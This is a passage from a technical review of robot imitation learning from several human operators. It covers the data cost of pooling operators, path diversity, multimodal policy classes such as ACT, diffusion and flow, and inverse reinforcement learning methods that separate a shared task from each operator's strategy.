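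The common slope is a simplification, because on Square, success rose less steeply with more data when the training set included Worse demonstrations. If the multiple were calculated with these different slopes at the 25-second limit, it would grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations.

### The cost of combining the two groups

To find out whether mixing adds a cost of its own, Guo and colleagues needed to know what a mixed set should achieve without one. Their *additive prediction* assumes that each demonstration keeps the value it has in a set from its own group:

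$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}(p)} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k(1)}.$$

With $k(1) = 1.55$, a Worse demonstration is worth about 0.65 of a Better one. A half-and-half set then has an average value of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1.55} = 0.82$$

per demonstration, and should need $1/0.82 = 1.22$ times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. The measured multiple was 1.37. Matching 40 Better demonstrations should therefore have taken about 49 mixed ones, but it took about 55.

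The extra 13% had a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. It stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late finishes don't explain it. On the Can task, the excess was 9%, with an interval of 1% to 17%. In a smaller experiment with diffusion policies, the estimate was also positive, but the interval included zero.

On Square at 100 seconds, mixing operators gave a lower success rate than using the Worse pair alone. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations, half Worse and half Better, succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations. The interval for this difference ran from 1 to 9 percentage points. Differences in the two groups' separate values can't explain the drop, because any weighted average of those values lies between them. The effect was absent with 24 demonstrations, where the two kinds of policy had 246 and 245 successes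 in 2,400 trials each.

With the standard training program, the Worse pair supplied 66% of the training material in a half-and-half set. To check whether the longer recordings had too much influence, Guo and colleagues trained 576 more policies, half of them with a program that picked every demonstration equally often. The excess at 25 seconds was 14% with that program and 15% with the standard one, so the extra weight of slow demonstrations was not the main cause.

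The remaining possible explanation is that the demonstrations conflict with each other. Guo and colleagues consider their result consistent with Shi and colleagues' argument that operators who move at different speeds give a learner conflicting actions, but they did not test this directly.

### Two experienced operators

A comparison within the Better pair comes closest to separating strategy from skill. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 40 Square demonstrations from B1, 40 from B2, or 20 from each, and repeated this with 12 *training seeds* (different random starting points). At 25 seconds, the log-odds of success were on average 0.60 higher for the single-operator policies than for the pooled ones (95% interval 0.20 to 0.99).

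The single-operator policies succeeded about 30% of the time, a log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting the difference of 0.60 gives −1.45, or a success rate of 19%. The ends of the interval correspond to about 26% and 14%. Allowing more time didn't reduce the difference, which was still 0.60 at 100 seconds.

The comparison uses the average of B1's and B2's separate results, so a small difference in skill between them shouldn't produce a cost by itself. They were in fact about equally good to learn from. Guo and colleagues calculated a multiple for each of the six operators, relative to the average of B1 and B2. They also recorded how long the resulting policies took to succeed:

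| Operator | Label | Data multiple | Median time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Better | 1.09 | 7.6 seconds |
| B2 | Better | 0.92 | 11.2 seconds |
| O1 | Okay | 1.20 | 16.8 seconds |
| O2 | Okay | 1.58 | 14.1 seconds |
| W1 | Worse | 2.53 | 18.5 seconds |
| W2 | Worse | 1.41 | 18.8 seconds |

These multiples come from only three seeds each. Still, O2's demonstrations seem to have been less useful for training than W2's, despite O2's better label, and W1's were much less useful than W2's, despite the same label. An operator's experience is a rough guide to how useful their demonstrations are.

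The table also shows that B1's policies were much faster than B2's. The two operators' demonstrations may have conflicted in speed, route, or both. Nobody sorted the demonstrations by route, so the experiment doesn't show that the operators' strategies differed in route. Pooling also cut each operator's demonstrations from 40 to 20, and having fewer examples of each person's way of working may explain part of the drop in performance.

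The comparison also involves only one pair of people. The interval of 0.20 to 0.99 reflects variation between training seeds with the same demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the result would differ for another pair of experienced operators. The evidence from other conditions is weaker. With 12 or 24 demonstrations, the estimated difference within the Better pair was 0.30 in both cases, and both intervals included zero. For the Worse pair at 40 demonstrations, it was 0.34, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.70.

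The 13% figure understates the full effect of pooling because Guo and colleagues compared a set from four operators with sets that each already pooled two. When they used single operators as the baseline, the Better pair needed about 40% more demonstrations than its members' separate values predicted (interval 17% to 68%), and the half-and-half set from all four operators needed about 51% more (interval 34% to 72%). These figures apply to 40 demonstrations and the 25-second limit.

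Mixing operators already required extra demonstrations, and differences in their skill did not seem to add many more. Guo and colleagues trained policies on pairs of one Better and one Worse operator. At first, the pairs looked very different. With 100 demonstrations, either Better operator combined with W1 needed about 30% more than the additive prediction, while B2 and W2 together needed about 15% fewer. This difference alone does not establish that B2 and W2 were especially compatible, in Gandhi and colleagues' sense of demonstrations that suit one another.

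But the additive prediction gives W1 and W2 the same value, even though W2's demonstrations were worth much more. Guo and colleagues therefore made another prediction, which used each operator's own value and included the penalty for pooling B1 with B2. On average, the four pairs needed only 3% more demonstrations than this predicted, with an interval from 6% fewer to 13% more. As far as this experiment could tell, the penalty for pooling a Better operator with a Worse one was about the same as for pooling two Better ones. This suggests that most of the penalty came from combining different people, whatever their skill.

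### Why adding weaker demonstrations still helped

Guo and colleagues also found that adding Worse demonstrations to a Better set improved policies. They doubled the set in four cases, the smallest from 12 to 24 demonstrations and the largest from 40 to 80. Success rose in every case at time limits of 25, 40 and 100 seconds. At 25 seconds, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped as much as adding about 18 more Better ones.

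This fits with the cost of mixing because the two results answer different questions. Consider three training sets for Square at the 25-second limit:

| Training set | Equivalent number of Better demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 40 Better | 40 |
| 40 Better and 40 Worse | about 58 |
| 80 Better | 80 |

Adding the Worse demonstrations helps a team that already has 40 Better ones, but a team that can choose who records all 80 gets more from the Better pair. If mixing operators had done no harm, the middle set would have been equivalent to about 66 Better demonstrations instead of 58.

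The same reasoning applies to the two Better operators. If their pooled set needs 40% more demonstrations, then 40 pooled demonstrations are about as useful as 29 from a single operator. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations from B1 would therefore probably improve with 20 more from B2, but would improve more with another 20 from B1. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the multiple measured at 40 demonstrations also holds for smaller sets.

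Adding a second operator's demonstrations may stop helping in larger datasets. In the simple averaging model of pooling, the benefit disappears as recordings from the first operator accumulate, and Guo and colleagues never added Worse demonstrations to more than 40 Better ones.

Worse demonstrations also take 1.93 times as long to record as Better ones. At the 25-second limit, a team needs 1.55 times as many of them to replace the Better pair, so the total recording time is about three times as long. The switch therefore saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. For adding Worse demonstrations to an existing Better set, the threshold is about a quarter. With a 100-second limit, the thresholds rise to 47% and 35% because late successes then count.

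### Changing the paths but not the people

In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the paths. In simulation, they used a motion planner, a program that computes the arm's movements, so differences in human skill could not affect the results.

They needed a measure of how much the shapes of the paths differ. *Geometric entropy* takes the parts of each demonstration in which the arm moves freely towards a target, and processes them as follows:

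1. It places 50 points at equal distances along each path, which removes differences in speed.
2. It shifts, rotates and scales the paths so that the position, orientation and distance of the target no longer matter.
3. It finds the independent ways in which the resulting shapes vary, and the variance $\lambda_j$ of each.

With $p_j$ as the share of the total variance that belongs to $\lambda_j$, the geometric entropy is

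$$H_G = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j.$$

The first term grows when the paths vary in more independent ways, and the second grows when the paths lie further apart. For example, doubling all the variances leaves the first term unchanged and adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the second.

Geometric entropy measures how spread out the paths are, but not how many strategies they contain. Suppose half of the paths pass a point at −1 and half at +1, giving a variance of 1. Paths spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73 also have a variance of 1, although many of them go through the middle. If the rest of the variation is the same, the two sets have the same geometric entropy. But only the first set has two separate strategies, so a policy that averages the paths would choose one that nobody demonstrated only in that set.

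Luo and colleagues controlled the spread by making the arm pass through a point on a circle above the target. A larger circle made the detours longer, and choosing the point at random made them more varied. In the cube-stacking task, the largest circle gave an entropy of 3.67 with random points but only 3.00 when every path used the same point. Long detours were therefore not very diverse if every path took the same one.

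Diffusion policies trained on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of cube stacking and peg insertion often succeeded more as diversity rose to a moderate level, then less as it rose further. The best level of diversity was lower with more demonstrations, which agrees with the averaging model. For π0.5, a large robot model pretrained on other data, success at stacking fell more or less steadily as diversity increased.

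Luo and colleagues explain these patterns by *task mastery*, or how well the learner can already do the task. A learner with low mastery benefits from seeing more situations, while one with high mastery mainly suffers from the inconsistency. This explanation risks being circular, because one can always say after a steady decline that mastery must have been high. To avoid this, they suggest first measuring success with low-diversity demonstrations, then using it to predict whether more diversity will help.

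Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of diversity for three tasks. Success rose and then fell with diversity only in cube stacking, where it peaked at an entropy of about 3.3. It fell steadily in the other two tasks, putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer. Luo and colleagues report the results by level of diversity, not by person, so the experiment measures the effect of different paths regardless of who recorded them.

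Their results suggest that differences in path can hurt a policy's performance independently of differences in speed. Guo and colleagues' operators may have differed in both, so the two studies don't show which matters more when demonstrations from real operators are pooled.

### Ten people and a toy egg

People often differ in where they carry out a task, even with identical equipment. In *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed teleoperation system that fits in a suitcase. Ten people with no teleoperation experience each tried ten times to crack a toy egg. One robot arm picked up the egg, both arms pulled it apart, and each half went into a bowl. All ten worked in the same place with the same setup, but each brought the arms together in a distinct zone.

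Myers and colleagues consider this variety useful for training. Their policies could complete the task but often failed to grasp objects precisely. They did not compare policies trained on one person's demonstrations with policies trained on everyone's, so it is unknown how much the different zones helped or hurt.

Mixing two operators' demonstrations may or may not make a policy fail. A policy that averages their zones and sends both arms to the midpoint may still crack the egg, but if it sends each arm to a different operator's zone, the arms never meet.

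Myers and colleagues also found that one person's zone shifted between locations. They attribute this largely to the height and position of the equipment, which changed the person's posture. A difference that looks like a personal strategy may therefore come partly from the equipment setup. If every operator records in a different place, a learner can't easily separate the effects of the operator from those of the place.

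Very large datasets often have this problem. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of first-person video intended for robot learning, recorded by 12,227 people in 15,548 environments, where an environment is one person's own kitchen, workshop or other workplace. The team chose this variety partly because earlier studies had found that policies generalise better with more training environments and objects. But adding people to such a dataset also adds places, so any improvement could come from the new kitchens and workshops. Separating the two effects would require several people to record in each place, as the ten egg-crackers did, with enough demonstrations from each person to train a policy on that person alone.

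## Can a more flexible policy keep the strategies apart?

A policy averages two routes around an obstacle only if it has to give a single action for each situation. Researchers have several ways to remove that restriction, and some work well when the demonstrations split into distinct strategies. But the resulting policies also do well on tasks where the demonstrations rarely split, so keeping strategies apart can't be the only reason they succeed.

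### Several bell curves, or a menu of actions

A *Gaussian mixture* policy outputs several bell curves. For each state, the network gives every curve a centre $\mu_k$, a width $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\ \mu_k(s),\ \sigma_k(s)^2\big),$$

where the weights add up to 1. The policy picks a curve according to the weights and draws an action from it. Suppose half of the operators pass the obstacle at −1 and half at +1. Two curves of width 0.1 give the action −1 a probability density of about 2. The best single bell curve has to stretch over both routes and gives it only 0.24, so training by likelihood favours two curves. If each curve covers all the controls, picking one also sets the throttle and elevators together.

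The designer has to choose the number of curves. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diffusion Policy* that this number is hard to specify, particularly for long sequences of actions.

Behavior Transformers instead sort the recorded actions into clusters. The network gives each cluster a probability and an *offset*, a small correction to the cluster's centre. With centres at −1, 0 and +1, an action of −0.93 becomes "centre −1, offset +0.07". The clusters keep left and right separate, and the offset restores the precision that the early flight researchers lost when they divided stick positions into ranges.

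### ACT and its unused style variable

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which is now widely used. ACT trains two networks together as a *conditional variational autoencoder*. The encoder compresses a demonstrated action chunk and the robot's joint positions into a short list of numbers, $z$. The decoder, the actual policy, receives $z$, the camera images and the joint positions, and is trained to reproduce the chunk. If $z$ indicates that the chunk goes left, the decoder doesn't have to average it with chunks that go right.

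The difficulty is that the encoder needs to see the future actions, which don't exist yet when the robot is working. Training therefore keeps $z$ close to a fixed bell curve centred on zero, by minimising

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL},$$

where KL measures how far the encoder's output departs from that curve. In principle, the robot could then draw a random $z$ and get a random strategy. ACT always sets $z$ to zero, so it produces one chunk for each observation, whatever the encoder learned in training.

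Zhao and colleagues nevertheless reported a large benefit from the encoder in two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. Removing the encoder made almost no difference with scripted demonstrations, but with human demonstrations average success fell from 35.3% to 2%. One person recorded all the human demonstrations, so even at face value the result is about variation within one operator's demonstrations rather than differences between operators.

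In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) repeated the comparison with the original code and could not reproduce the drop to 2%. With compressed copies of the images, success was 26.0% with the encoder and 45.2% without it. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, with an interval from −7.0 to 13.6. A modest benefit is still possible, but a drop to 2% looks very unlikely under these settings. Policies trained with random noise in place of the encoder's output handed over the cube 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% without it.

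The size of the penalty helps to explain why $z$ does so little. Datres and colleagues prove that, in the best solution to the training problem, $z$ carries at most $C/\beta$ nats of information about the action, where $C$ is the loss of a policy that ignores $z$ and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. In Kang's models $C$ was about 0.09, and ACT's usual $\beta$ is 10. The limit is therefore about 0.009 nats, just over 1% of the $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats needed to record one fair coin flip.

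A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether the robot handed over the cube high or low. At $\beta = 0.001$ the bound easily allows $z$ to encode that choice, yet $z$ still hardly helped the decoder. With no penalty, a simple classifier could read the choice from the encoder's output every time. But the decoder had then come to depend on $z$, so setting $z$ to zero, as ACT does on the robot, made the reconstruction error 3.6 times as large early in the task.

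### Turning noise into an action

Diffusion policies have no encoder. They learn to remove noise from actions, in a training loop with four steps:

1. Take a recorded observation and the chunk of actions that followed it.
2. Choose a noise level at random and add noise of that size to the actions.
3. Have the network predict the noise from the noisy actions, the noise level and the observation.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction.

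To act, the policy starts with a chunk of pure noise, $A^K$, and cleans it up over $K$ rounds:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $O$ is the observation and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The values of $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ change from round to round. Each round removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. After the last round, the robot carries out the first part of the chunk.

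It may seem odd that squared error, which caused the averaging in the first place, doesn't cause it here. The reason is that the network also sees the noisy action, which is a clue to the original one. Let the recorded action $a$ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the noisy action be $x = a + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$ is now the noise level. The odds in favour of +1 are then $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$ to 1, and the estimate of $a$ with the smallest squared error is

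$$\hat{a} = \tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the policy starts at $x = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 2$. In each round it halves the noise level and moves $x$ halfway to $\hat{a}$, and in the last round it moves all the way. Leaving out the fresh noise for simplicity gives:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Noisy action $x$ | Best estimate $\hat{a}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
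| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

At first either route could have produced the noisy action, so the best estimate is near the middle. As the noise shrinks, the estimate settles on the nearer route and the robot passes on the right. A start at −0.5 would have taken it to the left. In this idealised case, only a start at exactly zero leads into the obstacle.

*Flow matching* reaches a similar result by training a network to predict a velocity. Training mixes a recorded action $a$ with noise $z$ to get $I_t = ta + (1-t)z$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $a - z$ from $I_t$. To generate an action, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps. Most of Pan and colleagues' experiments use nine steps.

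Both methods have to map neighbouring noise values to actions that are far apart. If the network's output changes too gradually, some noise values will produce actions between the routes. A policy can therefore represent every strategy and still produce actions that belong to none of them. Datres and colleagues observed this problem with a flow policy that planned a whole path from one image. It succeeded 100% and 99% of the time in tasks with two and four routes, respectively. In two tasks with 16 routes, it learned nearly all of the routes but succeeded only 47% and 41% of the time, and large ranges of noise led to invalid paths.

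### Staying with the chosen route

A policy that samples afresh at every step can still alternate between left and right. Chi and colleagues tested for this in Push-T, a task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From a starting position that favoured neither route round the block, their diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one in each run. A Gaussian mixture policy with memory was biased towards one side. The Behavior Transformer used both routes but did not keep to either. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the policy choosing one action at a time.

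Predicting a chunk of actions makes the policy choose once for several steps. Zhao and colleagues found that ACT's success rate, averaged over scripted and human demonstrations, rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400. Keeping to one strategy probably accounts for only part of this gain, because chunks also reduce compounding error and help the robot get past pauses that appear in the demonstrations, where a single-step policy can get stuck.

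Carrying out actions in chunks slows the robot's response to changes. ACT's robot receives 50 commands per second, so a chunk of 100 lasts two seconds. If the cube slips just after a chunk begins, a robot that completes each chunk before observing again won't respond to the slip for almost two seconds. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps before replanning worked best for most of their tasks. Eight steps take 0.8 seconds at the 10 commands per second they used on a real robot. Gao and colleagues note that even a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot acts on it, so designers also have to decide when a new observation should replace the current plan.

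ACT can also predict a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions for the current moment. This *temporal ensembling* makes the motion smoother and lets the policy respond to new observations sooner. It suits a policy that gives one answer per observation, but if the policy samples routes, temporal ensembling could average a left-hand chunk with a right-hand one and blend the strategies again.

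Memory of recent steps can also keep a policy on its route. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion policies with and without access to the last five observations. Success rates were higher with access, rising from 64% to 93% at avoiding obstacles and from 57% to 85% at pushing blocks. The policies with memory also used a transformer, a more powerful type of network, so memory may not explain all of the improvement.

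Theory supports combining chunks with generative policies. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) show that a sufficiently strong learner can produce whole trajectories close to the experts', even when the experts use several strategies. The result requires the learner to predict sequences and low-level controllers to pull the robot back towards its planned path. Their method also adds noise to the data so that the probability of each route changes gradually from one state to the next, without averaging the routes.

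### Measuring variety as well as success

Success rates don't reveal whether a policy has kept all of its strategies. Jia and colleagues built a benchmark, D3IL, with roughly equal numbers of human demonstrations of each behaviour, such as each of 24 routes past six obstacles. If $\pi(\beta)$ is the share of runs in which a policy shows behaviour $\beta$, its *behaviour entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_{\beta} \pi(\beta)\,\log_{|B|} \pi(\beta),$$

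where $|B|$ is the number of possible behaviours. The entropy is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it uses every behaviour equally often.

A policy can score high on this measure even if it uses only one strategy from each starting position. For example, it might always push a box from the inside when it starts on the left and from the outside when it starts on the right, and its entropy could still be 1. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each starting position and average the results, which gives this policy a score of 0.

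Their results show how far success and variety can diverge. Each cell gives the success rate and then the entropy:

| Policy | Avoiding obstacles | Aligning a box | Pushing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action, with memory | 83.3%, 0 | 83.3%, 0 | 85.5%, 0 |
| Behavior Transformer | 74.7%, 0.84 | 64.5%, 0.54 | 72.4%, 0.79 |
| Variational, with chunks | 85.1%, 0.22 | 89.1%, 0.03 | 95.1%, 0.07 |
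| Diffusion, with memory and chunks | 89.9%, 0.86 | 84.9%, 0.75 | 92.0%, 0.86 |

The variational policy, based on ACT, succeeded more often than any other tested policy at aligning and pushing, but it did so with almost no variety. In the obstacle task, its entropy was equivalent to using about two routes equally often, compared with about 15 for the diffusion policy. That variety matters for predicting how different people act, but not for the solo test.

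Even high entropy doesn't guarantee realistic proportions. If nine operators in ten go left, the correct entropy is 0.47, but a policy that goes right nine times in ten also scores 0.47. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) uses unbalanced versions of the D3IL data to test whether a policy can reproduce a particular mix of behaviours.

Chi and colleagues' earlier comparisons measured only performance. In simulated Push-T, their better diffusion policy covered 91% of the target area on average, compared with 70% for the Behavior Transformer and 61% for the Gaussian mixture. On a real robot, diffusion succeeded in 95% of trials and the Gaussian mixture in 20%. But the policies also differed in their networks, in how many actions they predicted and in whether they commanded positions or velocities. In a task that involved pushing two blocks into two squares, changing the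 network alone reduced a diffusion policy's success rate from 94% to 11%.

Chi and colleagues also used robomimic's data, and their results give a rough idea of whether diffusion reduces the harm from training on a mixed group of operators. In the Square task with camera images, the mixture policy succeeded 59% of the time with one proficient operator's demonstrations and 38% with all six operators'. The diffusion policy's success rate fell less, from 92% to 84%. With exact object positions instead of images, the two drops were much closer, at 14 and 11 points. The six operators also differ in skill, so the drops may not come from mixing alone, and a smaller check with diffusion policies by Guo and colleagues left the effect of mixing itself uncertain.

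### Is multimodality the reason they work?

Pan and colleagues argue that more flexible policies offer little advantage, at least on the usual benchmarks. They compared flow policies with ordinary regression policies, which output one action, on 28 benchmarks, using the same modern networks for both. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, long a standard example of multimodality.

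They then tried to remove any remaining variety from the tool-hanging data. They had a trained flow policy perform the task without randomness, recorded it, and trained new policies on the recordings. Flow still did better than regression, by 72% to 64%, so something other than multimodality must contribute. But the gap was only 8 points, down from 20 with the human demonstrations (78% to 58%), so hidden variety in the human data may have mattered too. The gap may also have shrunk because the new recordings were easier for regression to copy.

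Pan and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from a policy that can't represent two strategies. Their *minimal iterative policy* predicts an action, multiplies it by 0.9, and passes the result back through the network to refine it. During training, the second pass receives a recorded action with a little noise added. On the hardest group of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks, the policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Adding noise without the second pass gave no improvement over regression, and a second pass without noise did worse. The benefit evidently comes from learning to correct a rough first attempt.

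It is less clear why this helps control. All these policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. But when Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, flow and the minimal policy gave actions more like those experts used nearby. They can't yet explain this difference.

Deterministic policies also completed a set of kitchen tasks in as many different orders as flow policies did. Pan and colleagues suggest that a deterministic policy switches between orders in response to tiny differences in what it observes. Jia and colleagues' second entropy measure would not count this switching as diversity, because the policy would always choose the same order from an identical start.

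Pan and colleagues agree that regression fails when the same state has two separate good actions, and show this in a toy example. But they argue that a few hundred demonstrations rarely include two conflicting actions in nearly the same state. In concurrent work, Datres and colleagues also found regression competitive on standard benchmarks, though not on the surgical task with two grasps. Their estimate of the number of separate behaviours in the surgical data rose from 1.5 for chunks of 10 actions to 2.3 for chunks of 30. A short chunk can end before the two grasps diverge.

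So the answer depends on the dataset. Pooling demonstrations from many operators at the same workstation should produce more near-identical states with different actions, which would make a flexible policy more necessary. But variety can still hurt a policy that is able to represent it. The diffusion policies that Luo and colleagues trained got worse once the demonstrated paths became too varied.

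### What flexibility can't supply

Even a perfect flexible policy learns only how common each strategy is in the recordings, not which one a new operator uses. If the policy remembers recent steps, it can identify the operator's route once they have set off. But if it clears its memory between demonstrations and 60% of the recordings go left, it gives left a 60% chance at every new start, even for an operator who has gone right a hundred times.

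Strategies that nobody recorded are a harder problem, because a better fit to the recorded operators can make a policy's worst predictions about a new operator much worse. Suppose a new operator lifts the arm straight over the obstacle, at sideways position 0. The mixture with two curves of width 0.1 gives this action a negative log-likelihood of about 49, while the single wide curve gives it 0.9. For an operator who passes at −1, the mixture gives −0.7 and the wide curve 1.4 (densities above 1 give negative values). The mixture is about two units better on the familiar route and 48 worse on the new one. Diffusion and flow policies can be overconfident in the same way, because their training also concentrates probability on the actions in the data.

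## Can a learner separate the shared task from each operator's strategy?

A flexible policy can store several strategies, but it doesn't record which parts of the behaviour the task requires and which are one operator's choice. GRAIL separated a pilot's goals from the effects of the controls. Later methods try to divide the goals into a part that all operators share and a part that differs. They do this well in simulations that fit their assumptions, but recordings alone aren't enough to tell whether those assumptions hold for real operators.

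### From actions to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a *reward*, a score for each state and action, that would explain the recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then look for actions that earn a high reward, even in situations that nobody demonstrated. A common version assumes that an operator produces a demonstration $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right).$$

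If one route earns a total reward of 2 and another earns 1, the operator takes the first about 2.7 times as often. The learner adjusts $R$ to make the recorded demonstrations as likely as possible.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, which is called *reward ambiguity*. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. But suppose a driver always completes the ten-kilometre trip along the only road into town. A reward of 1 for arriving explains this, and so does a reward of 0.1 for every kilometre driven. If the council later adds a loop to the road, a policy trained on the second reward will drive round the loop to collect more reward.

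### A shared reward and a personal one

Recording operators who use different strategies can reduce this ambiguity. If everyone who balances a pole lets it lean slightly left, a learner can't tell whether the task requires that lean. Recordings from people who let it lean right would suggest that it doesn't.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, built a method on this idea, Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD). It gives the users of strategy $i$ the reward

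$$R_i = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha_i \tilde{R}_i,$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the same for everyone, $\tilde{R}_i$ belongs to the strategy, and the researcher sets the weight $\alpha_i$ in advance.

The equation alone doesn't separate the two parts, because the learner could put the whole reward into $\tilde{R}_i$. MSRD therefore adds a penalty on the size of the strategy part. Suppose the combined rewards of three strategies in some state are 3, 4 and 5, and every weight is 1. If the task reward is 0, the sizes of the strategy parts add up to 12. If the task reward is 4, the strategy parts are −1, 0 and 1, and their sizes add up to 2. The penalty favours the second division, so the task reward captures what the strategies have in common.

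Training builds on *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), in which a reward and a policy improve by competing with each other:

1. The researcher sorts the demonstrations by strategy and creates one task reward, plus a strategy reward and a policy for each strategy.
2. The policy for strategy $i$ performs the task a few times.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that an action came from an operator, using the formula $e^{R_i}/(e^{R_i} + \pi_i(a \mid s))$. The learner adjusts both parts of the reward to make the classifier more accurate, subject to the penalty.
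4. The policy practises to earn more of the new combined reward, which makes its actions harder to distinguish from the operators'.
5. The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 for every strategy until the results settle.

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks with known rewards. In one, a cart balances a pendulum, and the demonstrations covered 20 strategies, most of which held it at different angles. In the other, a one-legged robot moves forward by hopping or crawling. They measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones, and compared MSRD with plain AIRL:

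| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy, pendulum (mean of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The comparison of strategy rewards used AIRL trained on each strategy separately. On the pendulum, the difference was only narrowly significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$). The result for the task reward is much stronger. AIRL's single reward had mixed the pendulum task with behavior specific to some strategies, so it scored demonstrations of the other strategies inaccurately.

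Chen and colleagues trained these simulated demonstrators on a task reward plus a bonus for being different from one another. MSRD assumes the same kind of sum, so the test was favourable to it.

In their third experiment, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls with a push, a slice or topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The task reward averaged 1.48 for real successful returns and 1.28 for copies that the researchers had altered to look like misses. But every student had watched a video of each stroke, and the researchers kept only recordings that resembled the assigned one. The experiment therefore separated three prescribed strokes rather than the students' personal styles.

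MSRD also needs a strategy label for every demonstration, and it assumes that all demonstrators perform the task nearly optimally. In the thesis *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, Chen (2020) treats differences in performance as a separate problem and develops other algorithms for it.

### Finding strategies without labels

Most datasets have no strategy labels, so a learner has to infer them. One approach alternates between sorting the demonstrations into groups and fitting a reward to each group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) builds on a 2011 version of this approach by Babes and colleagues. A demonstration can be split between groups. If it is twice as likely under reward A as under reward B, and both groups are equally large, it counts two thirds towards A and one third towards B.

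Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use this kind of sorting to learn personal preferences together with rules that apply to everyone. In their test, two simulated experts crossed a small grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled demonstrations, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. A habit that all operators share can look like a rule of the task. MSRD has the same weakness, because if every operator leans the pole left, its penalty moves the lean into the task reward.

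Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, find strategies without fitting a separate reward to each. Their policy receives a *code* $c$, a latent strategy variable that the computer draws at random before each run and then keeps fixed. One network compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, which pushes the policy to imitate them. On its own, this would let the policy ignore the code. A second network, $Q$, therefore tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is good:

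$$\text{bonus} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(c \mid \tau)\right] + H(c),$$

where $H(c)$ measures the uncertainty about the code before $Q$ has seen anything. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the policy ignores the code, $Q$ can only give each code a probability of one half, and the bonus is $-0.69 + 0.69 = 0$. If each code produces recognisably different behaviour, the bonus approaches 0.69. ACT's training penalises information in its style variable, whereas InfoGAIL rewards it.

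Li and colleagues tested this in a racing simulator, with 80 demonstrations of overtaking another car on the left or right. With two codes, the policy learned to pass on the left for one and on the right for the other. Without codes, it passed on the right and then swerved left once it was ahead, apparently imitating both kinds of demonstration. The second network also assigned 81.9% of the moments in the human demonstrations to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for standard clustering, which is little better than chance, and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels.

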